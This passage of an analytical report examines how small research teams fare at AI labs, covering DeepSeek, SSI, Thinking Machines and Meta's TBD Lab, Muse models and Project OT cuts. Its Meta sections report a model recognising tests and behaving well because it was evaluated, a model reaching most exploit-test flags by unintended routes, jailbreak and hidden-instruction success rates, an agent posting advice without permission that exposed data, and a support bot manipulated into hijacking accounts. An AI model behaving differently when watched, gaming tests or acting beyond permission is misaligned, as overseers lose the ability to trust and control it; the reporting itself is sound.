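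The total of 356 exceeds LabIndex's staff count partly because it includes everyone who contributed over several years. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reports also list people who had already left, marking them with an asterisk. The total therefore overstates the size of the research team at any one time, while the 31 may be closer to the number who have shaped the models throughout.

DeepSeek's staff are not ordinary by academic measures, although Liang calls them "very ordinary people". Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that the 31 key contributors averaged over 1,500 citations. The median was only about 700, because a few highly cited people raised the average. A year later the median had risen to 1,200, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own recent papers. The increase is therefore partly a result of the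 lab's success and not just an explanation for it.

DeepSeek may also have found it easier than American startups to keep these people. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations the Hoover researchers could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and Fortune (2026) noted that Chinese labs do not compete for the same pool of talent as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Chinese labs do compete with one another. Luo Fuli, who co-wrote the V2 paper, announced in November 2025 that she had joined the electronics company Xiaomi to work on its models. Still, DeepSeek's core group has not broken up, since 31 people contributed to everything from the first of the seven papers to V4.

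DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a lab can produce important research without many managers or the largest stock of chips. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, and Liang doesn't claim that it does.

### Sutskever's compute argument

Ilya Sutskever, whose belief in scaling helped persuade OpenAI to build GPT-3, now argues that a small lab doesn't need the most compute. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025, far less than its largest rivals, but Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that month that the gap in research compute was much smaller than the difference in funding suggests.

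His reasoning was that large labs use much of their compute for inference. Having a product also means employing engineers and salespeople and devoting a lot of research to product features. What remains is spread over many kinds of model and lines of work. With invented annual budgets, the argument runs like this:

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $20bn | $1bn |
| Inference | $10bn | – |
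| Final training runs | $1bn | – |
| Research on product features | $5bn | – |
| Left for other research | $4bn | $1bn |
| Lines of research sharing it | 10 | 2 |
| Compute per line | $0.4bn | $0.5bn |

The large lab starts with twenty times the small lab's compute and has four times as much left for open-ended research, but ends up with slightly less for each line of research. This is mostly because it chooses to split that compute among ten lines. If its leaders stopped eight of them, the remaining two would get $2 billion each, four times what the small lab can offer. The small lab has no similar reserve to redirect. Google did something like this when it merged its teams to build Gemini.

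Customers pay for inference, so treating it purely as a deduction is also misleading. Anthropic's customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, and that income can help pay for the next year's research chips. SSI depends on investors to fund its research chips.

Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that what matters is how a lab uses its compute, and that other labs have to split theirs among more projects. If SSI had spread its $3 billion over three years and spent all of it on chips, it would have had $1 billion a year, or $20 million for each of 50 people. At $5.5 billion a year, OpenAI would match that only if 275 or fewer people were directing experiments. So SSI could plausibly have been ahead in compute per researcher with less than a fifth of OpenAI's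 research compute.

Sutskever also questioned whether new ideas need the largest scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used two chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used at most 64 chips, which he thought were equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He granted that more compute helps to build the best possible system, especially when everyone uses the same methods. But he thought SSI had enough compute to show that its different approach was correct.

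Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among, say, fifty ideas. He said the Transformer became the standard design because people kept finding that it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This is a serious problem for a small lab, because the small experiments people remember are the ones whose ideas later succeeded at scale. In 2017, many other ideas had probably looked about as good on 64 chips.

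In July 2026 NVIDIA announced an investment in SSI and access to its newest systems, which together would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with what he told Patel, if SSI had tested its ideas at a small scale and wanted to build on them. It also suggests that he expects compute to limit SSI's next stage.

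### Two years without a release

Nvidia did not state the size of its investment in SSI. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist* for a figure of $5 billion, which brings SSI's total funding to $8 billion. That is about $160 million per employee, which makes SSI an extreme test of the case for small teams.

According to FutureSearch (2026), SSI released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its first 29 months, up to mid-November 2026. It had still released none by early December. An investor's rumour of an August launch proved wrong. FutureSearch forecast an 8% chance of any release or announcement in 2026 and a 42% chance that SSI would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

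SSI's silence doesn't mean it has failed, since it planned from the start to avoid product cycles and build only a safe superintelligence. Nvidia says it got rare access to SSI's research before investing, which is mildly encouraging, but Nvidia benefits when ambitious labs use its chips.

Sutskever told Patel that SSI could insulate itself from the rat race and difficult trade-offs that companies in the market have to face. Patel answered that aircraft and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever largely agreed. He said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and that this might affect SSI's plans. For now, independent researchers have no SSI model to test and no published safety method to criticise.

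### Departures from Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and brought along about 20 OpenAI colleagues. That summer the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. Verdict attributes this to the founding team's reputation, which means investors were paying for particular people who could leave.

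By spring 2026, 13 of Thinking Machines' original 42 staff had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to Business Insider reporting cited in Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*. Meta, which had earlier considered buying the company, was the most aggressive recruiter. Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, and Joshua Gross, who helped build Thinking Machines' tool for customising AI models, Tinker, did so in March 2026. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz left in January 2026, and Metz went to OpenAI.

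Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines in July 2026. She explained that the role had been harming her health and that she was looking for work with a narrower focus, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Within days she rejoined OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. Her case differs from those in which a rival offered more money. Founders of a small lab may have to recruit, raise funds and manage people as well as do research, while a large company can offer a senior researcher a narrower role.

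Pay and contracts probably explain more of the departures from Thinking Machines than its way of doing research does. Fortune reported that new labs can offer founding staff shares that may one day be worth billions, but that these shares are riskier and the labs struggle to match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay. Technology companies also commonly give employees none of their promised shares until they have stayed for twelve months, when they receive the first portion. Realtid notes that several departures came as early employees passed that date. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) suggests that investors should demand tighter terms for keeping founders.

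Thinking Machines also attracted talented people, including the creator of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, who left Meta to join. Investors still seem interested too. In November 2026 the company was preparing to raise another $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

### What one departure costs

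Compute per researcher is a bad guide to the harm done by losing key researchers, because it rises when people leave. If 13 of 42 researchers leave and the lab keeps all its chips, each of the remaining 29 has 45% more compute. That is not an improvement if one of the 13 was the only person who understood how the training data fitted together.

A small lab is especially likely to have people who are the only expert on some part of its work. Suppose five parts of its training system each have a single expert, and each expert has a 31% chance of leaving within a year, roughly the rate among Thinking Machines' original staff. The chance that the lab keeps all five is only 16%. If two people understand each part, the chance of keeping at least one expert on every part rises to 60%, and with three it is 86%. Having three experts on each part would take 15 people, which is 0.3% of a lab with 5,000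 staff but over a third of a team of 42.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that people leave independently. A departing leader may take colleagues along or unsettle those who stay. At least two more Thinking Machines researchers were reportedly leaving within days of the January exits, one of them also for OpenAI.

How much a lab loses when a researcher leaves depends on what that person knew and how much of it others had learned. MLA began with one researcher at DeepSeek, but it no longer depended on that person once a team had spent months on it and the company had published the design. But publishing doesn't protect a lab from every loss. Liang argues that DeepSeek can give away its models because its real advantage is the know-how its staff build up together. A rival that hires enough of them gets some of that advantage.

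SSI has so far survived one such loss. Gross, its chief executive and a co-founder, left for Meta in June 2025 after Sutskever refused to sell the company. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told Patel that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Sutskever's own departure would be more worrying, since both the technical direction and much of the investment seem to depend on his reputation. The same is true of Liang at DeepSeek. Neither company can reduce that risk just by paying its other researchers more.

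### Staying small with a product

Thinking Machines grew from about 40 staff to more than 150 in a year, while losing a third of its original team. Even if the other 29 original members all stayed, they would make up less than a fifth of the company, and each would have about four newcomers to bring up to speed. Brooks's warning about new arrivals applies here, although he was writing about a single late project.

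The growth coincided with the launch of Tinker in October 2025 and work on a new line of "interaction models", which *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) described in June. The need to support products is an obvious reason to hire, but the company also had $2 billion to spend and departed staff to replace, so it might have grown without a product.

DeepSeek has stayed much smaller relative to its reach. Its chatbot has had about 173 million downloads, and the company has around 200 staff if LabIndex is right. It can stay small partly because it publishes its models and leaves other companies to build on them. In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek would not need to develop applications itself if a full industry grew up around its models. Few American labs could easily copy this, because investors who have put in billions will want revenue. DeepSeek began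 with a hedge fund behind it and no plans to raise money.

Most new labs have yet to face the problem. Singh reports *The Economist*'s count of 29 labs founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI is the best-funded example. Sutskever's argument implies that after a launch, SSI would need engineers, salespeople and chips for inference, and that its researchers would spend some of their time on features for customers.

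## Meta's core research group of fewer than 200

In early 2025, Meta had billions of users, thousands of people working on AI and a huge stock of chips, but its models were falling behind. It tried to build a small lab inside the company, with about 50 highly paid researchers in charge of developing its next models.

### From Llama 4 to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Fortune (2026) recalled that Meta's Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025, and that an executive had to deny that the company had trained them on test questions. Patel and colleagues traced the failure partly to the fact that nobody had chosen between rival research directions. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that a lab needs some people improving its current model and others exploring new approaches. He said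 Meta had put all its promising ideas into Llama 3 and, without noticing, had stopped the exploration that should have supplied Llama 4, which left it behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word.

If Patel and colleagues are right that Meta needed someone to make decisions, a small group with one leader could help. Bosworth's explanation suggests that such a group could also have little time to explore what comes after the next release if everyone in it is working on that release.

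Soon after the launch, Zuckerberg asked for a call with Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what to do. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg remembers its first principle as "you don't need a lot of people", because what matters is talent density. The second was a willingness to start from scratch.

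In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, made Wang its chief AI officer and founded Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) under him. In the founding memo, which Fortune (2025) published, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's existing AI teams into MSL, including its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, and added a new lab to build the next generation of models. Wang had never led the training of a frontier model, as Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026) points out. Zuckerberg was betting on Wang's ability to recruit, set priorities and change direction.

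### Why Zuckerberg wanted a small group

In July, Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that he had become more convinced that small, talent-dense teams are best for frontier research. He said hundreds or thousands of people can work productively on one system at Instagram, Facebook and Meta's advertising business, because each can test a change without understanding the rest. For research on superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

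An advertising engineer can try a new ranking rule on a small share of users and keep it if those users respond better than everyone else. But training that improves a language model's coding may make its conversation worse, so someone has to weigh the effects together before the next expensive run.

Lambert draws the same conclusion, but only about the people who choose what goes into the training run. Zuckerberg's argument also doesn't specify a group size. If models become too complicated for anyone to hold in mind, shrinking the group won't help.

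Zuckerberg's other reason was recruitment. Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI* quotes him as saying that people he hired for other parts of Meta used to ask how large their responsibilities would be, while AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". He called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage, both for doing the work and for attracting the best people.

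Epoch AI estimates that MSL was using about 996,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. If half of them ran research and 100 people directed it, each person had about 5,000, compared with at most 30 chips per person on the Tülu 3 team. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, Meta's researchers had far more compute than most other AI researchers.

### TBD Lab's size, reporting lines and pay

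The group that trains the models is called TBD Lab, for "to be determined". It dates from August 2025, when Meta divided MSL into four parts. The other three work on products, infrastructure and longer-term projects. TBD Lab had about 50 members that September, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Zuckerberg described it as "very flat" and more like "a group science project". He set it no deadlines, reasoning that nobody knows how long research will take and that the researchers were already competitive enough. He also compared the lab to a boat, saying that one person who isn't pulling their weight does far more harm there than elsewhere in the company.

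By October 2026 the core model group had grown but still had fewer than 200 people, and probably nearer 100, according to a Fortune report cited by Exame. That month Wang told the podcaster David Senra that fewer than 200 people had built Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, counting both the model and the product. Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026) carries the interview in Chinese. Wang's figure includes product staff, who presumably aren't in the core model group, so the two figures cover different groups of people. Observer's *Meta Didn't Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026) calls the research group the largest of MSL's four groups. That is hard to reconcile with either figure, because MSL had several thousand posts in October 2025.

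Counts of Wang's direct reports differ much more. The organisation chart in *Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Huang, 2025) shows nearly 30, as does the January 2026 update (Mann and Huang, 2026). But the summary Huxiu placed above the Senra interview gives more than 200.

The higher figure is doubtful, because the same sentence of the summary puts the whole team at under 200. The lower figure may be somewhat too low, because the chart covers only about 60 senior people and could omit others who report to him. Even 30 is a wide span of control compared with the average of 12.1 that Gallup found in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), although a separate team that supports Meta's AI work had about 50 people per manager.

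If 30 of 100 researchers report to Wang and the other 70 report to one of those 30, each researcher has at most one manager between them and Wang. Some of the 30 probably run other parts of MSL, so the actual structure is less simple, but it has few layers either way.

The pay is harder to establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, a figure that Zuckerberg called exaggerated. Wang said it was wrong to think researchers were "just money-motivated", since most had good financial prospects where they were. According to Observer, he said they were drawn by compute per researcher, streamlined teams and support for ambitious research. Zuckerberg and Wang would both prefer people to believe that the work attracted recruits. The recruits got both the money and the chips, so their joining doesn't show which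 mattered more.

Even the highest reported pay is small compared with the cost of compute. Patel and colleagues reported a typical offer of about $50 million a year. A hundred people at that rate, surely more than Meta has, would cost $5 billion a year, which is less than 4% of the $130 billion or more that Meta expects to invest in 2026. Much of that investment serves advertising and other products, but a group that made the remaining chips even modestly more productive could still earn back its pay.

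### The October 2025 cuts

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 of MSL's several thousand jobs. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not TBD Lab, according to an Axios report cited by Reuters in the Cyprus Mail. Wang argued in an internal memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision, and that each remaining job would have more responsibility, scope and impact. Meta expected most of the people affected to find other jobs at the company.

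Saving money was probably not the main aim. At an assumed $500,000 each, 600 jobs cost $300 million a year, about 0.4% of the $72.2 billion that Meta invested in 2025. Wang's argument about conversations is more plausible, but it depends on which jobs Meta cut. Decisions get faster when a cut removes some of the teams involved or their right to be consulted. If ten teams have to agree to a change, cutting each from 50 people to 40 doesn't reduce the number of teams that have to agree.

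FAIR was also an awkward place to cut if Bosworth was right that Llama 3 had used up the ideas Llama 4 needed. Meta founded FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun to do long-term research. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and later called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". Some of FAIR's work may have duplicated what others were doing, but if the cuts also weakened Meta's search for new approaches, the damage would appear several models later, as it did with Llama 4.

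### Muse Spark and the Muse agent

TBD Lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026, after nine months in which Meta rebuilt its whole pretraining method. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new method needed less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick to reach the same performance. Meta measured this by training a series of small models and working out how their performance rose with compute.

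Muse Spark was competitive but did not lead. Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and at long agent tasks. In July an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on a coding leaderboard, according to Fortune, and Meta was renting rivals' models while it built its own. Soha's *Alexandr Wang dẫn dắt Meta phát triển AI* quotes two former employees with opposite views. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, was impressed by how much TBD Lab could do in a short time. The other said that Wang, Zuckerberg and the lab had set fairly low expectations for Muse Spark inside and outside the company.

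Wang described how the group worked in most detail in his interview with Senra. Early in 2026, he and Nat Friedman, who leads MSL's products, spent weeks using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A team then built a prototype of Muse in a week or two. The prototype was occasionally delightful but usually broken, and making it reliable took another seven months. The team listed more than 100 things a good personal agent should do. For each, it built an evaluation and set a minimum score for launch. Many versions of the model met about 80 of the minimums and missed 20. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to meet them all.

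A list like this helps explain why Zuckerberg wants people who understand the whole system. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each of 100 independent requirements would meet all of them less than 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, because training that fixes one behaviour can spoil another. Ten teams that each owned ten items might therefore keep undoing one another's work. Wang said Meta deliberately kept its other departments from getting involved. In his view, large organisations often produce patchwork products because every product manager wants something included.

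Muse launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and had 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Witman. A small team had clearly built something people wanted to try, but it could also put its product inside WhatsApp, which few small teams can do.

### Muse Wonder against its rivals

In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full, the first of the lab's models that Meta called frontier-class. The scores below come from Hindustan Times and The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

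| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Wonder | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 52 | 58 | 53 |
| Personal Superintelligence Index | 59.1 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 57.5 | – | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 13.1 | 10 | – | 8.6 |
| Vals (financial research) | 59.1 | 56.6 | 58.6 | – |
| HealthBench Pro (health questions) | 62.3 | – | 65.6 | 65.3 |

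The first row deserves the most weight because Artificial Analysis is an independent tester. It put Wonder Full level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Opus 5.5, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Wonder Full also trailed Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Some of Meta's other evidence is weaker because, according to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »*, Meta designed its own tests of memory and persistence and ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without adapting the prompts or tools to them. Wonder Full is also harder to check because outside developers cannot access it through a public API.

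Even so, Meta rebuilt for about fourteen months and went from a disappointing model to one close to the best, though Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead in November.

### How much the small group explains

More compute cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta already had plenty when Llama 4 disappointed. Its planned investment for 2026, $130–145 billion, is about twice what it spent in 2025, but most of it could not have produced working chips in time for Muse Spark. A method that needs a tenth of the compute helps far more than doubling the number of chips. So by April 2026, better methods had probably helped Meta more than new data centres had.

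But those methods may have come from the recruits rather than from the size of their group. MSL had hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by April 2026 it had also hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Many of the recruits came from rival labs that were already using techniques Llama 4 lacked. A group of 500 that included them might also have closed much of the gap. The tenfold gain also looks larger because Meta measured it against one of its own weaker models, though Meta said Muse Spark was more efficient than the leading base models it could compare.

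Compute probably mattered more for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, and found that Wonder Full did better than the trend from earlier Muse models predicted. Meta attributes this to a stronger underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

The core group also relied on many people outside it. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare Muse Spark's health data. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta created an applied AI engineering unit in March 2026 to serve as a "data engine" beside Wang's lab. At the launch of Muse Wonder, Meta credited "teams across Meta". An independent lab of 100 people would have to hire these people or pay for their work, so Meta's results are weak evidence of how such a lab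 would perform. They are better evidence for the arrangement Lambert describes, a small steering group inside a large company.

Zuckerberg's attention is another possible cause. Bosworth says Zuckerberg stopped treating AI as one of many bets and became "uniquely focused" on getting the compute and the people. In 2019, Google Brain's researchers had nobody who would do that for a giant training run. A chief executive who settles disputes over chips can speed up a group of any size.

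The effects that can still be attributed to team size itself are mainly the coherence of the Muse agent and the speed of decisions, and Wang is the main source for both. According to Huxiu, he compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than everything else, rather than to building a skyscraper. That comparison supports giving a small group most of the equipment only if its members are much better than others at knowing where to dig.

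Relying on a small group also concentrates the risk. Zuckerberg recalled in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100–200 billion before anyone had seen the new models, and that he asked Wang whether it would work. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took Wang aside several times to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". TBD Lab's members can hardly have felt free to take their time, though they may have had no deadlines from the top.

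### Resentment and departures

Mike Volpi, a director of Scale AI, said that spending billions to bring an outsider into a very senior post was bound to cause resentment, but that Zuckerberg and Wang were getting a lot of credit for making it work. Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* reports that some of Wang's actions at Meta had angered employees. Critics inside the company told Soha that Wang drove people relentlessly and presented gradual progress as something bigger. Resentment matters beyond morale because TBD Lab depends on engineers and data staff who earn far less than its members and who watched colleagues lose their posts in October 2025.

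High pay and plentiful chips did not keep everyone in the group. In its first months, Ethan Knight left after less than four weeks and returned to OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, the Thinking Machines co-founder whom Meta had recruited in October 2025, was leaving by September 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed leaving until Muse launched. The Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* says his reason is unknown. The delay presumably limited the immediate damage, but Meta had paid one of the highest salaries in the industry for about eleven months of work.

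### What Meta published on safety

Two teams separate from the people who trained Meta's models worked on safety checks. One covers preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and the other covers AI security. They wrote Meta's roughly 150-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which applies a framework that Meta updated in April 2026. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the update added the risk of humans losing control of AI and committed the company to publishing such reports.

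Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out a serious attack. It then filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse. With these in place, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", which its framework requires for release.

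The model was good at refusing dangerous questions and worse at resisting people who tried to manipulate it:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused hazardous biology requests (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Gave way to repeated, adaptive attempts to get round its rules | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Carried out harmful tasks of several steps | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
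| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The Meta report treats its tests of agents as a baseline for the future. Most of them involve an attacker who exploits outside tools that a user has connected to the model, a setup Meta AI did not have in April. Five months later, the Muse agent had access to users' email, calendars and work apps. It ran on a later version of Muse Spark, which may have resisted hidden instructions better, but Clubic says Meta launched the agent despite flaws found in testing.

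Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had observed. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. A model that does this may behave worse when it does not detect a test. In a follow-up, Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. It concluded that more research was needed but that the release could go ahead.

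Meta continued to publish reports as new versions appeared. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, and finds that it stayed within the same risk levels. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) is dated July 9, the day the model came out. For Muse Wonder, its most capable model, the company released a model card with its main conclusions and promised in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that a full report would be available soon. Customers could therefore use the model before outsiders could examine the full evidence for its safety.

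The card does contain a good example of checking a welcome result. The ExploitGym test asks a model to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden marker, or flag. Wonder Full retrieved 92 flags. Meta used two other AI models to review the attempts and found that Wonder Full had used the intended flaw to get only 21 of the flags and had reached the other 71 another way.

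## Meta's attempt to work with fewer managers and smaller teams

TBD Lab, Meta's core research group, has fewer than 200 people, while Meta as a whole had 75,472 employees at the end of June 2026. That year Meta tried to extend small teams and flat management to much of the rest of the company, with AI agents doing a large share of the work.

### Project OT

In 2023, Meta asked many managers and directors to take non-managing jobs or leave, a process it called "flattening", according to Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. Its 2026 plan, code-named Project OT for "Organization Transformation", was more ambitious. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, traced the plan to a leadership retreat at Zuckerberg's Hawaii compound in January. This Reuters investigation drew on scores of internal documents,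 posts and recordings, and on information from more than 20 people.

Meta had been testing parts of this approach since July 2025, when Ime Archibong, a vice-president of product management, set up five "pods". Each had two or three engineers, a designer and a set of AI tools. The pods tried to build prototypes in four weeks instead of following a fixed six-month plan. In October a colleague of Archibong's wrote a guide to help other teams do the same. Engineers and designers would all become "builders", the layers of middle management would disappear, and each pod would report to a senior unit head. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that pods of three to five people were meant to replace product teams of 10 to 20.

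Executives considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, the equivalent of replacing a team of ten with a pod of four. They planned two waves of cuts, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected the total to at least match the roughly 25% that Meta had cut three years earlier.

On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave of layoffs, but the first went ahead the next day. Meta confirmed that it had notified about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, that they were being laid off, and a source said another 7,000 would move to AI work, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). The layoffs fell disproportionately on managers. In a memo that week, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Zuckerberg said employees appreciated having "greater ownership" and being able to carry out their ideas without bureaucracy.

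Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed, that it had two waves, and that the most drastic scenarios cut some teams by up to 60%. But it called this a "scenario planning exercise" for some teams, which covered transfers and unfilled posts as well as layoffs. It said several major units were not involved, that it never meant to lay off 60% of its workforce, and that leaders had dropped the second wave before deciding how many people would lose their jobs.

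This reply is consistent with the documents, since companies often study cuts that they don't make. But Meta did carry out the first wave of Project OT, and by June at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted pods. We don't know how large the second wave would have been. Gergely guesses in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of the company.

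Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then, employees were openly rebelling and some investors were asking what Meta's AI spending had achieved. In July Zuckerberg also told staff that the agents had not improved as fast as he had expected over the previous four months, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. He still expected benefits within three to six months. If Meta had made the November cuts based on its original forecast, many teams could have lost their people before the agents could replace them.

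### More code and more incidents

Reuters also obtained internal figures on what Meta's engineers and agents were producing. They compare 2026 with the previous year:

| Measure | Change in a year | Level if the year before was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 320 |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | 136 |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 140 |
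| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | +70% | 170 |

The Next Web, Engadget and Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* all took the same incident figures from Reuters, so they are not independent sources for them. Meta declined to comment on the data.

The total time staff spent on incidents rose by 70%, but there were also 40% more incidents, so staff time per incident rose by about 21% (1.70 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.21). The incidents may have been harder, more people may have worked on each one, or the people who knew the systems best may have left.

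Output grew along with incidents, so incidents per feature barely changed (140 ÷ 136 = 1.03) and incidents per code change fell by more than half (140 ÷ 320 = 0.44). The second ratio is rough, because the code figure covers only internal systems and the incidents may come from anywhere in the company. But it shows that incidents could have risen without the average change becoming more dangerous. Meta may have been making far more changes, most of which did nothing users would notice.

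Someone still has to check those changes. A company that makes 3.2 times as many changes with 10% fewer people has about 3.6 times as many to check per person. If people can't keep up, they will let more changes through unread or rely on other agents to check them.

Some of the trouble began before the May layoffs. Infrastructure teams were warning about reliability by March, and according to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were taking large, disruptive actions that a human would be unlikely to take. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes one case from around that time. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on its advice exposed a large amount of data for more than two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta gave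 the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

So the layoffs cannot have caused all of the increase, though they may have made it worse. Gergely reports that infrastructure and product teams lost about 10% of their engineers to layoffs and a further 20–30% to transfers, which would reduce a team of 20 to 13 or 14. Some of the transferred engineers had been the only ones with critical knowledge of their systems. In June, after these losses, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, simply by asking Meta's new AI support bot to change the account's email address. A larger team might have caught such a basic flaw, though it could also have missed it if it was rushed.

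Agents also helped with incidents in at least one part of the company. The abstract of a talk at @Scale (2026), an engineering conference, describes an agent that had investigated over 1,000 incidents in Meta's recommendation systems. The agent cut the time between detecting a problem and containing it by 60%, and matched senior engineers' judgment about 80% of the time. These results were reported by the tool's own developers, but they don't contradict the Reuters figures, because if agents deal with the easy incidents, the ones left for people will take longer on average.

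The company-wide totals are decent evidence that Meta's reorganisation as a whole was going badly, but poor evidence about team size, because layoffs, transfers, the loss of managers and a surge in AI-written code all came within a few months. A better test of team size would take the 11 or more units that adopted pods, count incidents before and after each unit switched, and compare the change with that in similar units that kept their old teams.

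### Fifty people to a manager

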